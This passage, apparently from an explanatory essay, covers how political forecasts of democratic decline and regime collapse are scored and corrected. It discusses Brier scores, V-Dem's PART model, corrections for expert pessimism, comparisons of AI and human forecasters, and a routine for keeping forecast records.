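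The democratic principles behind the index don't mention AI. Someone using it to study whether AI entrenches political power would need to add events, such as the armed forces giving one supplier's AI control over most of their drones, or an agency letting software order arrests without a person's approval.

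## Testing and correcting the forecast

One outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a regime given a 4 percent chance of falling does fall, the forecaster may have been badly wrong, or this may have been the one case in 25. To tell the difference, researchers score many forecasts together.

### Scoring a probability

The most common score is the Brier score, or mean squared error. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

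Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a country has a 4 percent chance of becoming less democratic. Without squaring, an honest forecast has an expected gap of 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.077, while a forecast of zero has an expected gap of only 0.04, so the forecaster would do better by reporting zero. With squaring, the honest forecast does slightly better, averaging 0.0384 compared with 0.04 for a forecast of zero, where lower is better.

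Some researchers prefer a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if an event with forecast probability f happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Someone who gives a regime no chance of ever ending gets an infinitely bad score if it ends, however good their other forecasts are.

The share of forecasts that turn out right is a poor measure for rare events. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimated the chance that each of 169 countries would drop to a less democratic category within two years. About 4 percent of countries, or seven of the 169, drop in a period that long. The table compares three invented forecasters in a period when seven countries drop. The third warns about 15 countries, including five of the seven that drop.

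| Forecast | Share right, counting a warning as "yes" | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 96% | 0.041 |
| 4% for every country | 96% | 0.040 |
| 33% for 15 countries, 1% for the rest | 93% | 0.031 |

The forecaster who found five of the seven countries ranks last by the share of forecasts that were right, but first by mean squared error. That forecaster's error is still only about a fifth lower than the error from assigning every country the base rate. The base rate's score on the same questions is a much better comparison than the 0.25 that comes from always answering fifty-fifty, because an error of 0.04 would look excellent next to 0.25.

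A calibration plot shows where forecasts are too high or too low. The analyst groups the forecasts, for example into those from 0 to 10 percent and those from 10 to 20 percent, and plots the average forecast in each group against the share of events that happened. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that events happened less often than predicted. Good forecasts also have to separate risky countries from safe ones. If events happen in 4 percent of cases, a forecaster who gives every country 4 percent is well calibrated but rates Norway and Mali as equally risky.

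### The record of statistical forecasts

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the American government, keeps records of civil wars, mass killings and abrupt moves towards autocracy dating back to 1948. One well-known model built on these records used a country's type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination. Forecasters can no longer run the model on new data. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the discrimination measure had not been updated since 2009.

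The researchers built a replacement model with three predictors: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last crisis. To test it, they ranked countries from riskiest to safest and measured what share of the warnings were correct as they moved down the list. They summarized the results as the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect list scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.02, because crises began in 2 percent of country-years. The model scored 0.108 for years before 2000, which the researchers had used to choose the predictors, and 0.078 for 2000 to 2015, which they had kept aside.

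The three-predictor model did about four times as well as chance on years it had not been fitted to, but most of its warnings were false alarms. An automatic method that picked about 11 predictors from the same candidates scored only 0.038, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in the older data. The three-predictor model also seemed to predict too many crises in the riskiest countries. Baillie and colleagues suggest this may be because instability has been declining since the late 1960s.

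*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) had the same problem with a falling base rate. It gave Burundi the highest risk of a coup attempt, at only 12 percent, and forecast about five attempts worldwide. Ward and Beger warned that five was probably too high, because their models were fitted to data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, while recent years had seen two to four. Scaling the forecasts down would have been reasonable in 2017 but a mistake a few years later, when coups returned to the Sahel.

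V-Dem's forecasts, called Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART), used far more information. The team gave over 400 variables to three algorithms and averaged the results. One algorithm was a logit model that shrinks the influence of weak predictors, and the other two combined many decision trees. To imitate real forecasting in its tests, the team trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009, used data from 2010 to forecast 2011–12, then added a year and repeated the process.

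For the 2010s, PART's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that used only the base rate. PART's other published score, 0.85, means that it had given a country that dropped a category a higher risk than one that didn't 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These scores are good, but PART and the model by Baillie and colleagues predict different events, so the scores don't show that PART is six times as good. A country just above one of V-Dem's thresholds can change category after a tiny decline, and PART's inputs showed which countries were close. Its tests also used V-Dem's 2022 release, in which some experts may have rated earlier years knowing what came next. Both scores depend only on the order of the countries, so doubling every probability would leave them unchanged.

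PART's last public forecasts, for 2022 and 2023, would be a fairer test, since nobody knew the outcomes when V-Dem made them. Nobody appears to have published a score for them. Scoring them would require the saved risk forecast for each of the 169 countries and V-Dem's categories for 2021 to 2023. The categories would all need to come from one later release, so that revisions to old scores aren't mistaken for transitions. Even then the result would be weak evidence, because the share of countries with a transition has varied in V-Dem's records from 1.4 to 10 percent a year, or about two to 17 countries.

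Newer work forecasts the end of regimes directly. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* uses data on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years to make monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. Its models, presented in 2025, estimate separate risks of coups, takeovers by incumbents, popular uprisings and liberalization guided by those in power. Forecasts made that year can't be fully scored until 2028.

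Estimating the risks separately would help detect an effect of AI. If AI surveillance prevents uprisings, a model that doesn't account for AI should predict too many of them in the autocracies that use such surveillance most. Suppose the model's probabilities for those countries add up to ten uprisings over a decade and only five happen. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7 percent of the time, even if uprisings were independent of one another. Something other than AI could also explain the shortfall, just as falling instability led to overestimates.

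### Correcting pessimistic experts

Statistical models can't forecast events they have no variables for, such as a president ignoring a particular court. Forecasters usually ask experts about those events and can score their predictions in the same way.

Andrew Little, one of the two critics of expert ratings of democracy, helped Bright Line Watch check its experts' forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for democracy in the United States. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that the experts gave these events an average chance of 45 percent, and 22 percent of them occurred. In the October 2024 survey, the average forecast was 44 percent, and 11 percent of the events occurred.

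The higher the probability experts gave an event, the more they overestimated it. Individual experts' forecasts below 10 percent were about right, but events they gave a 40 to 50 percent chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and events they gave over 90 percent happened 61 percent of the time. Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists. The experts who rated American democracy lowest did only slightly better than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question.

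Little then tried two remedies. One took the median of all the experts' forecasts for each event, and the other replaced each forecast with the rate at which events with similar forecasts had happened.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

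Little compares these scores with the 0.25 from always answering fifty-fifty. A harder benchmark is to give every event a 22 percent chance, the share that actually happened. That scores 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but it shows how much the experts' pessimism hurt their scores. The uncorrected individual forecasts did worse than this benchmark, and the uncorrected median only matched it. The corrected median did clearly better, so the experts did know which events were more likely, even though their probabilities were too high.

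The correction can be large. In November 2024 the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, would be removed by the end of June 2025. The corrected forecast was 14 percent. The parliamentarian kept her job, so the corrected forecast scored 0.02 and the original 0.25. The correction also lowered the forecast that Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend removals, from 70 percent to 41 percent. It barely changed median forecasts near certainty, because 13 of the 16 events with a median above 75 percent had happened.

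But Little estimated the correction from events before Trump's second term. If presidents now break more norms, the correction could make forecasters complacent when alarm is justified. A forecast of 14 percent scores better than one of 50 percent as long as such events happen less than 32 percent of the time, the midpoint between the two. So these events could become quite a bit more common before the correction made forecasts worse.

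The improvement from 0.20 to 0.10 is probably somewhat overstated too, because Little seems to have measured it on the same 69 events used to derive the correction. Many of those events also depended on each other. If several concerned the aftermath of one election, for example, a calm aftermath would have counted against the experts several times.

Later results don't show whether the experts are still too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch published no new accuracy score in July 2026, but it reported on the Metaculus forecasters behind the U.S. Democracy Threat Index. The five events they had rated most likely for 2025–2026 had all happened. Two events they had thought unlikely had also happened. A firm that had donated to a group linked to the president received a large contract, which they had given a 13 percent chance, and a senior officer moved into politics early, which they had given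 a 7 percent chance.

Scoring only the events that have happened would make these forecasters look too optimistic. A question can resolve as "yes" on any day, but most can resolve as "no" only when the period ends. This is another case of censoring. Fair scoring is possible only after all the questions with the same deadline have closed. Four of the 11 events happened before the index was launched, so they don't test anyone's foresight.

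### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can now give a second opinion on hundreds of questions at little cost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of systems still matters, since a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points behind the professionals.

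The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from its own long-running comparison. However, some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the price they were shown. A system can therefore do well on ForecastBench by staying close to the market price, but few markets offer a price for whether a regime will last until 2046.

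On questions about American democracy, the AI systems were most useful for research. Preseen and FutureSearch found that the officer's candidacy already met the conditions of its question while the Metaculus forecasters still gave it a 7 percent chance. FutureSearch also found the contract that settled the other surprise. But both systems sometimes interpreted the rules too loosely. Preseen gave a 98 percent chance that some state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and FutureSearch gave 61 percent, because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not think qualified. The Metaculus forecasters gave 3 percent.

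On questions about 2027–2028, which no past event can settle, the AI systems and the Metaculus forecasters mostly agree. But they disagree on one question that matters for entrenchment, which is whether the president or another official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order. The Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 45 percent, while the three AI systems put it between 11 and 17 percent. When forecasters disagree this much, comparing their reasons is more useful than averaging their numbers. Agreement among the AI systems is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people, because the systems may rely on similar models and the same news.

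### From months to decades

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that contests built on short-term questions support only limited conclusions about AI forecasters. The company sells predictions by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is correct. A question that closes in three months mostly rewards finding the latest news and not overreacting to it. A forecast for 2046 depends on whether machines will replace soldiers and how rulers will use those machines, so success on short-term questions is little evidence of skill at long-term ones.

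There is little direct evidence of how well people make long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

| Topic | Experts' mean squared error | Non-experts' mean squared error |
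|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat both the non-experts and a forecast that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no clear difference, though both groups beat the base-rate forecast. Errors grew with the time horizon on both topics, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

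This shows that some 25-year political forecasts can be better than guesses. But the 1988 survey had only 13 participants, four of them experts, and the 1997 survey had 34. The only new nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose outcomes that change in only 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. At a hazard of 3.8 percent a year, about 62 percent of autocracies would fall in that time, so their collapse may be harder to forecast.

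Forecasters may also misjudge how fast AI will advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, and included some shorter-term questions as a check. By mid-2025, 38 of these had been resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. This gives forecasters who expect automated armies to be far off a reason to consider earlier dates, though systems that do well on tests are still far from being able to control a city.

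We would not learn much from waiting for 20-year forecasts to resolve, either. The earlier illustrative forecasts gave an autocracy a 54 percent chance of collapse within 20 years without AI, and 47.5 percent after averaging over possible effects of AI. If the second figure is right, using it lowers the expected squared error by only 0.004. An 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement that small would require following about 1,850 independent regimes for 20 years each, but the world has only 92 autocracies. A forecast of 33 percent, from someone who expects machines to replace soldiers soon, would be easier to test because it is further from 54 percent, but the test would still require about 160 regimes.

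### Keeping a record

The long forecast therefore has to be judged partly by the shorter forecasts that go with it, such as whether a police force will run reliably with half its former staff by 2030. A forecaster can make that possible with a simple routine:

1. Write down the question, the date, the probability and the source that will settle it. Record the base rate and the adjustment for AI separately, so that a later reader can see which was wrong.
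2. Forecast several deadlines and check that they fit together. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance within five years means 19 percent within ten and 41 percent within 25. Someone who gives 10, 11 and 12 percent needs a reason to think the danger will fade.
3. State in advance which evidence would change the forecast, and how likely that evidence is under each scenario.
4. Update on fixed dates, such as each March when V-Dem publishes its scores, and after major events such as a coup or a ruler's death. Keep the old forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good model, because it dates each set of forecasts and leaves resolved and cancelled questions visible.
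5. Allow for the time that has passed. After five years without a collapse, the chance of one by the original 20-year deadline falls from 54 to 44 percent, even if the yearly risk hasn't changed. Those five years say little about AI. In the earlier weighted forecast, they would raise the weight on the scenario in which the ruler needs far fewer people only from 10 to 11 percent.
6. When all the questions with the same deadline have closed, score them and score the base rate alongside.
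7. Correct for a habitual error, such as pessimism, only after dozens of questions have closed, and test the correction on questions that played no part in estimating it.
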